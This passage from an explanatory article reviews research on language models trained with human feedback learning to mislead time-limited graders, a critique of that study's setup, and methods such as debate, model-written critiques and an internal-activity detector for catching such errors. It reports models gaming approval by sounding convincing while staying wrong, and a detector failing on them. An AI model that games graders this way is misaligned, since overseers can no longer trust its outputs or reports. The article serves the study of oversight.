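We can't tell from the experiment how much the time limit contributed, because every grader of a given task had the same limit. The graders of the reading task used all their time, so some might have caught more errors with more time, while others may have lacked the skill. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study graders of differing ability, or tasks beyond these two.

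Time pressure also played little part in producing the rewards. The people whose verdicts trained the first reward model had no time limit, and the programming reward was automatic. Chatbot Arena's visitors may well vote quickly, but they had no deadline. The experiment therefore shows that training on imperfect rewards can make errors harder for time-limited graders to catch, but not that the graders' deadlines led the models to produce such errors.

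### Problems with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and reran one of its three settings. They found that the reward models in the reading task never saw the passage, so they could not check arguments against it. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the shortened ones.

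A model that can't find the correct answer can raise its score only by making its argument sound better. This is like the first version of the two-feature example, in which no answer was both correct and confident. In the critics' rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", to nearly every question.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the full passage mattered. Even then, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the new model or the new prompts had removed part of the original problem.

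Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information on purpose, because real graders often can't check a long text either. That is a fair reason to hide the passage from the reward model, although they don't mention doing so in the paper. It is a weaker reason to hide it from the model in training, since a developer would normally want that model to be able to answer correctly.

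The repaired experiment had no human graders, so we don't know how convincing the remaining wrong answers would be. Suppose graders still approved 70% of them. With 28% of answers wrong, about 20% of all answers would be both wrong and approved, compared with 35% when half the answers are wrong. Better accuracy would then reduce the harm considerably, even if each mistake were just as hard to spot.

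The programming result has held up better, partly because nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited how long a program could be. They think these flaws explain some of the effect but would be surprised if the flaws explained most of it. They agree that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues report.

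Both teams used models far weaker than the leading chatbots of 2026. A stronger model will get more answers right, but its remaining errors may be harder to find. Graders' false-positive rates with a stronger model could therefore be higher or lower than those in the table.

### Giving graders more time or help

The reading task comes from QuALITY, a dataset developed by Richard Pang and colleagues (2022). They found that people without a time limit answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, while those who had only 45 seconds to search the passage got about half right. Time makes a large difference when people have to find the answer themselves, but this comparison didn't include a chatbot arguing for a wrong answer.

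Some kinds of help also improve accuracy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had people answer QuALITY questions without seeing the passage. Those who saw only the question and the possible answers got 60% right, while those who read a debate between two language models, each defending a different answer, got 88% right. The models could see the passage, and a tool showed the judges which quotations were genuine. The judges had no time limit, so a grader with three minutes might benefit less.

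William Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read criticisms written by a language model. The study included summaries that people had written to be subtly misleading. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help doesn't test it on deliberately misleading text. Help that exposes careless mistakes may do little to expose the errors that remain after a model is trained for approval.

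Automatic detection could in principle spare graders some of the work. Wen and colleagues tried a method that looks for signs of wrong programs in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

Researchers could measure the effect of time directly by randomly giving graders three, ten or thirty minutes for the same outputs, some from before training and some from after. They could offer half of each group a critique or a debate. A useful target would be an approval rate below 50% for wrong outputs, because only then would a majority vote start to remove errors again.

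A developer who can't afford to have a whole dataset graded slowly can still have a sample graded that way to check the trained model. Carefully grading 250 randomly chosen outputs would estimate the model's accuracy to within about six percentage points. If the hurried graders' approval rises by 14 points during training and the accuracy estimate from careful grading stays flat, the developer should suspect that the model has mainly become more convincing.
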